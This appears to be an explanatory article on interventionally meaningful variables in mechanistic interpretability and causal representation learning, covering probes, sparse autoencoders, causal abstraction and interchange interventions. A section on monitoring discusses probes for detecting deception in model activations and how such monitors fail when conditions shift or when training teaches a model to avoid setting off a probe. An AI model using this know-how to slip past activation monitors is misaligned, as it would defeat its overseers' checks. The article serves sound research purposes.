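# Interventionally meaningful variables in mechanistic interpretability and causal representation learning

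## Neural network activations, latent variables and interventions

Mechanistic interpretability studies how trained neural networks, such as language models, arrive at their outputs. Its researchers look for the quantities inside a network that drive its behaviour. Causal representation learning, a neighbouring branch of machine learning, tries to recover the hidden quantities that produced raw data such as images or text. Both took their present form in 2020 and 2021, largely in separate research communities and with different mathematics. Song (2026) argues in *Understanding Language Models 1* that both fields seek variables that are "interventionally meaningful" and not just descriptive.

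A variable is interventionally meaningful when changing it has a definite effect that researchers can predict and test. The temperature dial on an oven is an example. The sum of the temperature and timer settings is a valid summary of the oven's state, but it isn't interventionally meaningful. A sum of 200 could mean 180 degrees for 20 minutes or 20 degrees for 180 minutes, so nobody could predict what setting it to 200 would do to a cake. Much of the difficulty in mechanistic interpretability and causal representation learning comes from distinguishing these two kinds of variable when neither is labelled.

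### Activations and features

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, applies a function whose parameters were learned in training, and outputs a new list. In the notation of *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), the input $x$ is $a^{(0)}$, layer $l$ computes $a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)})$, and the last list is the output $y$. The list $a^{(l)}$ is the network's activation at layer $l$ for that input, and each entry is a neuron.

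Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute an activation for every token at every layer. Each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) write that the residual stream has hundreds of numbers per token in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

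A researcher can record every activation while a model processes a film review, but this doesn't show what the activations represent. Single neurons are often poor units of analysis. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They call such neurons "polysemantic". The axes of the residual stream also have no special standing because, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out, the model would behave exactly as before if one rotated the whole space together with the matrices that connect the layers to it.

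For this reason researchers usually work with features. A feature is a direction or subspace of activations that someone proposes as one unit of meaning, for instance a weighted sum of neurons that is high for praise and low for complaint. Joshi and colleagues count any subspace as a feature and treat its meaning as an empirical question, while Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, require a feature by definition to be predictive of its concept and causally relevant to it. Joshi and colleagues' geometric definition is more convenient here because it allows a proposed feature to fail such a test.

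A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a concept from activations. For sentiment, it might be a logistic regression, $\hat{y} = \sigma(w^\top a + b)$, where $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. The researcher fits $w$ and $b$ to reviews with known labels, and the vector $w$ is then a candidate for the sentiment direction.

Steering means adding to or rescaling part of an activation while the model runs, in order to change its output. In the simplest version, the researcher replaces the activation $a$ with $a + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a feature's direction and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength.

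Probes and steering usually start from a concept that the researcher has in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such list. It is a second, smaller network whose encoder $E$ turns an activation into a long vector of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and whose decoder $D$ rebuilds the activation from the few that remain. Barez and colleagues give the standard training loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert a - D(E(a)) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert E(a) \rVert_1\right].$$

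The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the absolute feature strengths, weighted by $\lambda$. Penalising the number of active features would be more direct, but the gradient of that number is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it. The decoder's directions are normally fixed at length one. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate, without making the features any sparser. Neither term involves a concept or the model's output, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature stands for, often from the texts that activate it most.

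### Causal models and the do notation

A causal model consists of variables and the mechanisms that set their values. The usual formal version is the structural causal model, which Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, write as a set of assignments

$$X_i := f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i).$$

Here $\mathrm{PA}_i$ (the "parents") are the variables that directly cause $X_i$, the function $f_i$ is the mechanism, and $U_i$ is noise, everything else that affects $X_i$. The arrows from parents to children form a graph without loops. The sign $:=$ denotes assignment, as in a computer program, so changing a parent changes the child but not vice versa.

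For example, a film reviewer's opinion $Z$ depends on the film's genre $G$ and on personal taste $U_Z$, so $Z := f_Z(G, U_Z)$. The text of the review $X$ depends on the opinion, the genre and the reviewer's writing style $U_X$, so $X := f_X(Z, G, U_X)$. Readers see the text and probably know the genre. The opinion is a latent variable because nobody observes it directly.

An intervention on $Z$ replaces the assignment for $Z$ and leaves the other assignments unchanged. A hard intervention, written $do(Z = z)$, replaces $f_Z$ with the constant $z$. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as setting the variable externally and "overriding its natural causes". A soft intervention changes the function or the noise, so $Z$ still varies but by a different rule.

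All this assumes that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same. Schölkopf and colleagues state this assumption as a principle of independent causal mechanisms and illustrate it with weather stations. Austria and Switzerland have different distributions of altitude, but the mechanism by which altitude produces temperature, $P(T \mid A)$, should be nearly the same in both. If we instead factor the joint distribution into $P(T)$ and $P(A \mid T)$, neither factor carries over from one country to the other.

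Seeing and setting come apart whenever two variables share a cause. Open umbrellas are evidence of rain, and closing them does not stop it. Schölkopf and colleagues also use the old example of storks, whose numbers predict human birth rates across Europe, perhaps because economic development affects both. Some invented figures show the size of the gap. Suppose half of all regions are rural, storks nest in 80% of rural regions and 20% of urban ones, and birth rates are high in 80% of rural regions and 20% of urban ones whether or not there are storks. With $s$ for storks, $b$ for a high birth rate and $r$ for the type of region,

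$$P(b \mid s) = \sum_r P(b \mid s, r)\,P(r \mid s) = 0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68,$$

$$P(b \mid do(s)) = \sum_r P(b \mid s, r)\,P(r) = 0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.5.$$

Seeing storks raises the estimate from 50% to 68% because storks are evidence that the region is rural, but releasing storks everywhere leaves it at 50%. You could not tell which calculation applies from data on storks and births alone, however much you had, because the same joint distribution can arise whether storks bring babies, babies attract storks, or something else causes both.

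A trained network is itself a causal model, and an unusually convenient one. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, treat its computation graph as the full causal graph from input to output. The layers are the mechanisms, and the researcher has all of them in a file. To carry out $do(z = z_2)$ on some component $z$, one overwrites its value partway through a run and lets the later layers compute as usual. If $m$ is a measure of the output, such as the probability of the word "good", and $z_1$ is the component's natural value on input $x$, then the indirect effect of the component is

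$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2)).$$

The replacement value $z_2$ may be zero, the component's average value over many inputs, or its value on a different input. Replacing the value with one from a different input is called an interchange intervention.

### Pearl's three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who introduced the do notation, sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) illustrates the first two with the questions of what a symptom indicates about a disease and whether taking aspirin will cure a headache. Counterfactual questions are about how a past event would have gone if something had been different. All three kinds of question can be asked about a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

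An associational question, such as whether the model's activations differ between positive and negative reviews, can be answered by observation alone. The quantity of interest is a conditional probability such as $P(y \mid a)$. Joshi and colleagues imagine a linear probe that predicts sentiment from the activations at layer 12 and is right on 92% of new texts. This would show that a linear classifier can extract sentiment from layer 12, but not that the model uses that information.

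An intervention tests whether changing the activation changes the classification, and the relevant quantity is $P(y \mid do(a := a'))$. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2023) describes an experiment that removed a single direction in activation space, running from negative to positive sentiment, while the model classified film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. Nearly half of that loss came from removing the direction at commas alone, which suggests that the model collects the sentiment of a clause at the punctuation mark that ends it. The result is good evidence that the direction matters on this dataset, but about a quarter of the above-chance accuracy survived, so it does not show that the model relies on this direction alone.

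Counterfactual questions concern a single case, such as whether a model that labelled a particular review negative would have labelled it positive if its sentiment feature had taken a high value. Pearl answers such questions in three steps: infer the noise from what actually happened (abduction), set the variable to its new value (action), and run the model forward again with the inferred noise unchanged (prediction). Joshi and colleagues hold that standard experiments on activations perform only the action step, and that most interpretability claims described as counterfactual are actually interventional.

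The objection seems too strict for raw activations. Schölkopf and colleagues note that a quantity of the form $P(A \mid B, do(C))$ is an ordinary interventional one when $B$ is empty and a counterfactual when $B$ contains all the noise. A network with fixed weights and no random sampling has no noise beyond its input, which the researcher knows. Rerunning the network on the same review with one activation overwritten therefore answers the counterfactual question about that activation. The objection applies when the question is about *sentiment*, because the researcher then has to say what else in the activation should stay the same, and that requires a model of which variables the activation contains.

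*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) arranges the levels in a hierarchy, in which answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Predicting the effects of steering from probe results therefore requires causal assumptions, no matter how many probe results there are.

### What each field starts from

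According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish a new line of work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier and were increasingly doubted at the time. The work appeared as the Circuits thread, a series of articles by OpenAI researchers that ran from March 2020 to April 2021. Its opening essay, *Zoom In*, proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks and that the weights connect them into circuits, small subgraphs that carry out recognisable algorithms. Some of the group then moved to Anthropic and began studying language models. In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues compared the aim of mechanistic interpretability to reverse-engineering a compiled program into readable source code, and started with transformers of at most two layers.

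Researchers were experimenting on activations before the term "mechanistic interpretability" existed. Mueller and colleagues trace the current wave of causal work to 2017 and 2018, when researchers began to force individual neurons on or off and to use probes to edit activations. In its strict sense, "mechanistic interpretability" covers only research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, but Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that many papers use the term for any inspection of a model's internals, whether or not the method is causal.

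Interpretability researchers can read any number in a network, change it and run the model again as often as they like, but they don't have a list of the network's variables. Song shows that if activations are a matrix of directions $W$ times a vector of feature strengths $A$, then for any invertible matrix $R$ the product $(WR)(R^{-1}A)$ gives the same activations from different directions and strengths. Researchers therefore need something beyond the activations, such as a preference for sparse solutions, to choose one of the infinitely many descriptions.

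Causal representation learning starts with much less. Schölkopf and colleagues set out its programme in February 2021 and defined it as "the discovery of high-level causal variables from low-level observations". Research on causality had mostly taken its variables as given, in the form of columns in a table with headings like "blood pressure" and "exercise". A photograph has no such columns. It has pixels, and the programme treats them as the output of an unknown mixing function $G$ applied to a small number of latent variables:

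$$X = G(S_1, \ldots, S_n).$$

In one of their illustrations, a finger moves and a cube falls. Only a few latent variables change, but many pixels do, and a learning method can exploit that difference. Earlier work on "disentangled" representations generally assumed that the latent variables are statistically independent. Schölkopf and colleagues treat this as a special case, in which no variable causes another, and point out that the assumption is often wrong. Forks and knives, for example, tend to appear together, but a good representation should still represent them separately. Olah and colleagues had already made the connection from interpretability research in 2020, noting that separating polysemantic neurons into pure features is essentially the problem that disentanglement researchers study.

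Researchers in causal representation learning usually cannot intervene on the process that generated their data. For example, they cannot change a reviewer's opinion of a film and have the review written again with the same genre, style and mood. They work instead with available variation, such as data from several environments, pairs of observations from before and after a change, or occasionally a real experiment. The field's theorems are about identifiability, which means whether this evidence and the stated assumptions are enough to determine the latent variables.

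In causal representation learning, "sentiment" is therefore a property of the reviewer that helped produce the text, whereas in interpretability it is a quantity inside the language model that processes the text. The model may compute with a cruder correlate of the reviewer's opinion, such as the number of flattering adjectives, rather than with the opinion itself.

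## Why predicting from activations is not enough

Variables that influence an outcome are usually harder to find than variables that predict it, but researchers in both fields need them because they want to know what would happen if something were different. A variable can predict an outcome without influencing it, so researchers need evidence about interventions. They also need a reason to prefer one set of variables to the others that fit the same data, because neither activations nor pixels come already divided into the variables that have the influence.

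Researchers in both fields are explicitly interested in "what if" questions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach practical goals such as controlling it. Arbitrary inputs include kinds nobody has recorded, and controlling a network means intervening on it. In causal representation learning, Schölkopf and colleagues want representations that support planning as well as recognition. For example, a model that estimates a patient's risk of heart failure from blood pressure may not be able to predict whether persuading the patient to exercise would lower that risk.

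### A toy network with an unused copy

The gap between predicting and influencing already appears in a network with one input $x$, two neurons and one output $y$:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = x, \qquad y = h_1.$$

A probe on $h_2$ recovers $x$ with no error on any input, but the network doesn't use $h_2$ to compute its output. If we run the network on $x = 3$ and overwrite $h_2$ with 10, the output is still 3. If we overwrite $h_1$ with 10 instead, the output is 10.

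Recording more runs would not reveal this. Because $h_1$ and $h_2$ are equal on every input, the formula $y = a h_1 + (1-a) h_2$ fits the recordings exactly for any value of $a$. Different values of $a$ give different outputs only when the two neurons differ. If we overwrite $h_2$ with a new value $h_2'$, the formula predicts that the output will change by $(1-a)(h_2' - x)$. The output doesn't change, so $a = 1$. In a network this small, we could also look up the zero weight on $h_2$. Working out a neuron's effect from the weights is much harder in a language model, where a value passes through many nonlinear layers before it can affect the output.

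If we train the probe on both neurons, any two weights that sum to one give a perfect probe, and a standard penalty on large weights makes them equal. Steering along the resulting direction changes the output because the direction includes $h_1$, even though half of the probe's weight is on a neuron that does nothing. A successful steering experiment is therefore evidence about the direction as a whole, and each part needs its own test.

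### Decoding and use in trained networks

Barez and colleagues point out that a sufficiently expressive probe can score well by exploiting noise, even when the network doesn't contain the concept. Hewitt and Liang showed in 2019 that probes could fit randomly assigned labels, which is why careful studies compare a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on random labels. But this comparison doesn't detect an unused copy like $h_2$, because the information is present there.

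*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a case that may be of this type. In Llama-3 8B and two Qwen-3 models, a probe on the activations at a prompt's last token predicted well which animal the model would name in the next sentence. The researchers then replaced those activations, at every layer, with activations from a prompt that led to a different animal. The model named that other animal less than 10% of the time, and its answer changed at all in under 30% of cases. The choice of animal therefore did not depend mainly on the activations the probe read, perhaps because the model could still work out the original animal from earlier tokens, which were left unchanged.

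Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined the parts of a single probe direction. They gave Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements with an instruction to answer "True" or "False" deceptively, and started from a truth probe whose direction does affect the answers. An SAE split the activation $a$ into feature strengths $f_i$ and directions $d_i$, so that the score from a probe with weights $w$ was roughly

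$$w^\top a \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w^\top d_i).$$

They ranked the features by $|w^\top d_i|$, the probe's weight on each, and separately by how much a small change in $f_i$ would shift the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would give fewer than one. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it for 27%. Removing features that ranked high only on the probe's list changed 6% of answers, and removing random features changed 1%.

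Some of that difference follows from the design, because Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly for their estimated effect on the output. The low figure for features with large probe weights is more informative, but it varies with the statements tested and the way features are selected. On held-out statements, the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. The weight $w^\top d_i$ also ignores how active a feature is, and selecting features with activity taken into account changed 17.6% of answers. Removing the shared features did not make the model honest. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers went from "True" to "False" and only 4 went the other way, which suggests that the features make the model more likely to say "True" whether or not that is correct.

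Decodable patterns can also be a poor guide to how a whole class of models works. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) studied models that replace written reasoning steps with "latent thoughts", activations that the model feeds back into itself before answering. In the latent thoughts of one such model, Coconut, earlier researchers had decoded what looked like a systematic search through a graph. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a control model without the feedback. Removing the latent thoughts barely affected Coconut's accuracy on the graph puzzles (from 98.0% to 97.8%), but it cut the accuracy of a version trained for arithmetic from 35.7% to 7.7%. The decoded search was therefore no evidence that Coconut needed its latent thoughts for the puzzles, and the puzzle result would not have predicted the large drop in arithmetic.

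Activations can also affect a model's answer in layers where a probe is less accurate. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid until it made no errors. The model computed an activation for each image patch and took its answer from an extra summary token. In the final layers, a probe could recover the total count from an object's patch with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing the patch's activation with one from an image with a different count had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did worse on such patches, but the replacement changed the answer from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1. Huang and Chang checked only one model and 20 pairs of images. For that model, choosing layers by probe accuracy would have led to the wrong ones.

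### Dividing activations and pixels into variables

The candidate variables so far (two neurons, a set of SAE features, the patches of an image) were given in advance. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022), Olah compares activations to a computer program's memory. Someone reverse-engineering a program without its source code has to work out which stretches of memory form one variable, and then what each variable stands for. The instruction `y = x + 5` is meaningless to anyone who doesn't know what `x` and `y` are, and their meaning ultimately comes from how operations elsewhere in the program use them. On this view, even a complete record of a variable's values leaves out part of what defines it, namely how the program uses it.

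Olah also considers defining a feature as any function of the input, but finds this unsatisfactory because a "car and cat detector" would then count as much as a car detector. The network's architecture doesn't settle the choice of units either. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, respond to several unrelated things, just as neurons do. However, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a transformer's MLP layers, which process each token separately, give as sparse a description as SAE features. Neurons may be better units than many researchers had assumed. But sparsity means that few units are active at once, and it remains to be tested whether each can change without the others.

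Pixels are worse candidates because a change in lighting alone may alter all of them. Schölkopf and colleagues add that the right level of detail depends on the task and on which interventions are possible, so a cutlery set might be one variable for some purposes and several for others. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) cites interpretability research as evidence that training a network to predict well doesn't reliably produce suitable variables. It turns to causal representation learning for a way to choose among sets of variables that fit equally well.

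### A working definition

These difficulties suggest four conditions. A variable is interventionally meaningful, for a given behaviour and range of inputs, to the extent that:

1. researchers can set it to a chosen value, and it is clear what setting it involves;
2. setting it changes the behaviour in a way that they can predict beforehand;
3. the intervention leaves other variables alone, apart from those that this variable influences;
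4. the prediction also holds on inputs that played no part in finding the variable.

In the toy network, $h_1$ meets all four conditions. The copy $h_2$ fails the second because the only correct prediction about changing it is that the output stays the same. The sum $h_1 + h_2$ fails the first because setting it to 10 could mean $h_1 = 10$ and $h_2 = 0$, which gives an output of 10, or $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = 10$, which gives an output of 0.

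An activation can influence the answer without satisfying the second condition. Huang and Chang ran a model on an image of three objects and on a version that kept only one of them. They then copied the remaining object's middle-layer activation from the first run into the second. If that activation carried the total count, the answer should have changed from 1 to 3. It changed to 2 at some layers and never reached 3. The activation therefore influences the answer, but "the total count" is the wrong description of it.

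The third condition fails when two concepts always change together. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a method that learns whatever differs between paired texts. If sentiment and topic always shift together in those pairs, the method recovers a mixture of the two, and changing that mixture will change both. Tiwari and colleagues checked for damage by confirming that the model still answered "True" or "False" and that its output probabilities shifted only slightly. These checks rule out gross disruption, but a slight shift could still involve more than one concept.

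An intervention that works where researchers first try it may not work on new inputs. Joshi and colleagues cite edits to a model's stored facts that stop working when someone paraphrases the question, and steering vectors whose strength is wrong outside the texts used to derive them. The range of inputs a prediction should cover depends on the claim. A feature that controls sentiment in English film reviews can be interventionally meaningful for those reviews even if it has no effect on French ones.

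*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, similarly requires a mechanistic explanation to be "localized, compositional, predictive on new examples, and testable by interventions". The explanation must be compositional because it covers a whole behaviour, so its parts have to fit together. The four conditions here apply to one variable at a time, so they require that an intervention on that variable leave the others alone. A variable can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree, and the result can depend on how researchers set the variable, since there is often more than one way to give it the same value.

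### Matching the two vocabularies

*Understanding Language Models 1*, Song's February 2026 blog post on this shared aim, translates between the terms of the two fields. A feature corresponds to a causal variable, and a circuit to a causal graph over the variables relevant to some behaviour. Patching, steering and ablation (removing a component) correspond to interventions. Saying that a circuit explains a behaviour is then a counterfactual claim about how the behaviour would differ if those variables had other values.

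This is a useful guide to what an author commits to by making a claim, but none of the pairs matches exactly. Joshi and colleagues list four things that interpretability researchers call features: single neurons, directions, the elements an SAE learns and the nodes of a circuit. Unlike calling something a latent variable, calling it a feature in any of these senses assumes nothing about how the data arose. A feature is at best a candidate for a causal variable inside the network, and it may be a copy like $h_2$. Song also cautions that describing activations as sums of directions is a modelling assumption, and that the underlying variables may be nonlinear functions of the activations.

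The nodes of a causal graph are variables, but the nodes of a circuit are often attention heads or whole layers, which would be mechanisms in a causal model because they compute one value from others. A causal graph is also supposed to include every direct influence among its variables, whereas patching typically finds one set of components that is enough to change the behaviour. Other sets may also be enough, so the phrase "the circuit" can be misleading.

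Overwriting an activation is, in the strict sense, an intervention on that activation. It is also an intervention on sentiment, for example, only if the overwritten part represents sentiment and nothing else, which is usually what the experiment was meant to find out. In causal representation learning, researchers seldom make the changes themselves, so they may not know which latent variable a change affected.

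Song compares interpretability to causal discovery with known mechanisms, and causal representation learning to the discovery of mechanisms with unknown variables. This contrast is slightly too simple, because interpretability researchers also have to find their variables, as Song acknowledges when discussing rotated directions. Song regards the sparsity of SAEs as the constraint that singles out one description. Joshi and colleagues disagree, because several sparse descriptions can reach similar scores on the training objective. If they are right, an SAE gives researchers a reasonable set of candidate variables, but they still need interventions to choose among them.

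### An audit of 186 claims

The ICML 2026 position paper by Joshi and colleagues includes a pilot study of how often interpretability papers use stronger language than their methods support. The study covers 186 claims from 50 papers dated 2021 to 2026 and grades each claim's method and wording separately on Pearl's three levels.

| Level | Methods | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Probing, recording which SAE features are active | "correlates with", "is decodable from" |
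| 2. Intervention | Patching, ablation, steering | "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
| 3. Counterfactual | Tests of necessity, proofs of uniqueness | "encodes", "computes", "the circuit" |

The gap is the wording grade minus the method grade, or zero if that is negative. Training a probe and writing that the model "encodes" a concept gives a gap of two. Hedging did not change the grade, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes".

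Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, extracted and graded the claims under human oversight. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5 again, then graded the same claims using a fixed prompt. People defined the levels and reviewed the worked examples that guided the models. A check of 43 claims against the original papers found that 84% needed no correction.

One claim had no valid method grade. Of the other 185, 99 (53.5%) had a gap, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%. The gap was one level for 76 claims (41.1%) and two levels for 23 (12.4%). Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate of gaps, 64%, and applied papers had the lowest, 35%. Lack of space in abstracts doesn't seem to explain the gaps, since the rate was 53% both in abstracts and elsewhere.

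The confidence interval accounts for which papers were sampled but not for disagreement between graders, which was considerable. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when graders agree perfectly and 0 when they do no better than chance, was 0.66 for methods and 0.56 for wording. The wording grades fell below the threshold of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% with DeepSeek V3 as the grader to 66% with Mistral Large. Opus 4.5 found gaps in 42% of claims with the fixed prompt, nearly 12 percentage points fewer than in the supervised session.

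Some of the grading rules are also debatable. The codebook that the models followed classifies "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues recommend to other researchers lists "X encodes Y" under association. The same sentence about a probe would therefore be two levels too strong by the codebook but acceptable by the checklist. When Joshi and colleagues regraded 12 claims whose gap was due only to conventional phrasing, the overall rate fell to 47%.

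Joshi and colleagues say the audit measures how readers could interpret the wording, not whether the findings are wrong or what their authors meant. One paper used for calibration had strong wording and several independent replications. The papers were not a random sample, and graders trained on much the same literature may share the same errors. The audit is decent evidence that loose causal language is common in interpretability, but the grading isn't precise enough to support "roughly half".

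### Monitoring and changed conditions

Many uses of a probe don't involve changing anything. A company that wants to detect dangerous requests or signs of deception in a model's activations needs accurate predictions, and for this purpose $h_2$ is as good as $h_1$. Barez and colleagues don't count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability, but a probe can still work as a monitor. In a 2026 study of probes for monitoring Google's Gemini models, Kramár and colleagues reported how well the probes performed without making claims about the model's mechanisms. Joshi and colleagues cite this as an example of careful wording. Some researchers go further and think interpretability in general should be judged by how useful it is on well-chosen tasks.

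The objection is correct as long as conditions stay as they were when researchers trained the probe. Suppose the toy network copies $x$ into $h_2$ only when the text is English, and all the training texts were English. On a French text, $h_2$ stays at zero, so a monitor on $h_2$ also reads zero, whatever the network outputs. A monitor on $h_1$ can't fail this way because the network takes its output from $h_1$. Less artificial failures are fairly common. Joshi and colleagues cite probes on SAE features that did poorly when the data changed, and Kramár and colleagues reported that some of their own probes failed to generalise.

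Conditions may also change because of the monitor. Schölkopf and colleagues describe a credit score based on a person's debts and address. People who want a better score can pay off debt, which probably makes them more likely to repay a loan, or move to a wealthier neighbourhood, which probably doesn't. Once people start moving to improve their scores, address becomes a worse predictor of repayment. Something similar could happen if developers trained a language model to avoid setting off a probe on $h_2$. Training could alter the copy without changing $h_1$ or the output.

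This doesn't mean that every monitor should read a causal variable. The middle-layer patches in Huang and Chang's network influence the count, but a probe recovers the count from them poorly, so a monitor that read them would work badly. A variable can also drive the output without matching the concept people care about, as the features that push Gemma towards "True" do. Joshi and colleagues concede that nobody has yet tested whether their framework can predict in advance which changes in the data will break a method. If conditions change slowly and someone can label fresh examples, regular retesting may well take less work than a causal analysis. Retesting helps much less when conditions change without warning, or when nobody can tell from the output that the monitor has missed something.

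## Testing an internal variable by swapping its value

To test whether a network computes with a particular variable, researchers write a small causal model that contains the variable, choose a place in the network where it might be, and change the value there. The causal model predicts the new output beforehand, which makes the second condition of the working definition, that setting a variable has a predictable effect, precise enough to score.

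*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network first computes $S = a + b$ and then $S + c$. It could also start with $b + c$ or $a + c$, or add all three numbers at once. These procedures all give the same answer on every input, so checking the network's answers can't distinguish them.

### Causal abstraction and alignment maps

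The hypothesis is that a simple causal model $\mathcal{H}$, here the two-step sum, describes a detailed causal model $\mathcal{L}$, the network. $\mathcal{H}$ is a causal abstraction of $\mathcal{L}$ if the two respond alike to matching interventions. An alignment map specifies which interventions match. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines this map by giving each variable $X$ of the simple model its own group of network variables $\Pi_X$, such as a set of neurons, and a function $\pi_X$ that converts the group's activations into a value of $X$. For the adder, $\pi_S$ might convert both 8.97 and 9.02 into 9. The groups can't overlap, and some neurons may belong to no group.

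Let $\tau$ be the function that applies all the $\pi_X$ at once, so that it turns a complete state of the network into a complete state of the simple model. Let $\omega$ be the matching translation of interventions. Then $\mathcal{H}$ is a causal abstraction of $\mathcal{L}$ if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_i) = \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)},$$

where the subscript means the state that a model reaches after the intervention. On the left, we intervene on the network, let it finish and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and run the simple model. Both routes have to give the same answer.

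The simple model leaves out most of the network's detail. Geiger and colleagues show that any alignment map amounts to dropping some variables, merging others into groups, and treating some different values as the same.

The equation applies only to interventions that have a translation. If someone sets the neurons in $\Pi_S$ to numbers that no input produces, it is unclear what value of $S$ they represent. Activations copied from another run avoid this problem, because the researcher knows which input produced them and can look up $S$ for that input in the simple model. This is the main reason for testing causal abstraction with interchange interventions.

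### Swapping a value in the adder

An interchange intervention needs a base input, which the network processes while its state is changed, and a source input, which supplies the new value. For the adder, it goes as follows:

1. Run the network on the base input (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on the source input (4, 5, 6) and record the activations at the location where $S$ is supposed to be. In the simple model, $S = 9$ for this input.
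3. Run the network on the base input again, overwrite that location with the recorded activations, and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Compare the output with the simple model's prediction. With $S = 9$ from the source and $c = 3$ from the base, this is 12.

If the location were unused, the output would stay at 6, and if it held the sum of all three numbers, the output would be 15. An output of 12 rules out both possibilities, but the location could still hold a sum other than $a + b$. Each number in this source is 3 more than its counterpart in the base, so a location that held $b + c$ would also give 12 (1 + 11), as would one that held $a + c$ (2 + 10). The source (5, 4, 8) would be a better choice because it also has $S = 9$, so the expected output is still 12, but $b + c$ would give 13 and $a + c$ would give 15.

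### Interchange intervention accuracy

Because single pairs can mislead, researchers run many and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the simple model predicts. For a set $D$ of pairs of base inputs $b$ and source inputs $s$,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbb{1}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{swap}}(b,s) = \mathcal{H}_{\text{swap}}(b,s)\right].$$

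The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. If the adder's numbers run from 1 to 10, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, so researchers usually test a random sample.

A network can answer every question correctly and still fail some swaps. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give the example of a network that computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1, with two neurons:

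$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2.$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2 > 1$, which is correct for all four inputs. Suppose the hypothesis is that $h_1$ holds $x_1$ and $h_2$ holds $x_2$. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, swapping $h_1$ should make both $x_1$ and $x_2$ count as 1, so the output should be "true". But $h_1$ is 0.45 in the source run and $h_2$ is 0.5 in the base run, so their sum is 0.95 and the output is "false". There are 16 ordered pairs of base and source inputs for each neuron, and 6 of the 32 swaps give a different output from the one the hypothesis predicts, so the IIA is 81.25%.

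This score is worse than it sounds, because overwriting a neuron with no effect on the output would score 75% on the same test. In three quarters of the pairs, the swap leaves the simple model's output unchanged. For the adder, an unused location would score only 6.7%, the chance that two random inputs have the same $S$. An IIA therefore needs a baseline for its task. A score of 100% over all possible pairs means that the simple model, with that one intermediate variable, is a causal abstraction of the network.

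### Variables spread over several neurons

Training doesn't force a network to give each variable its own neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, describe another AND network, whose neurons hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ.$$

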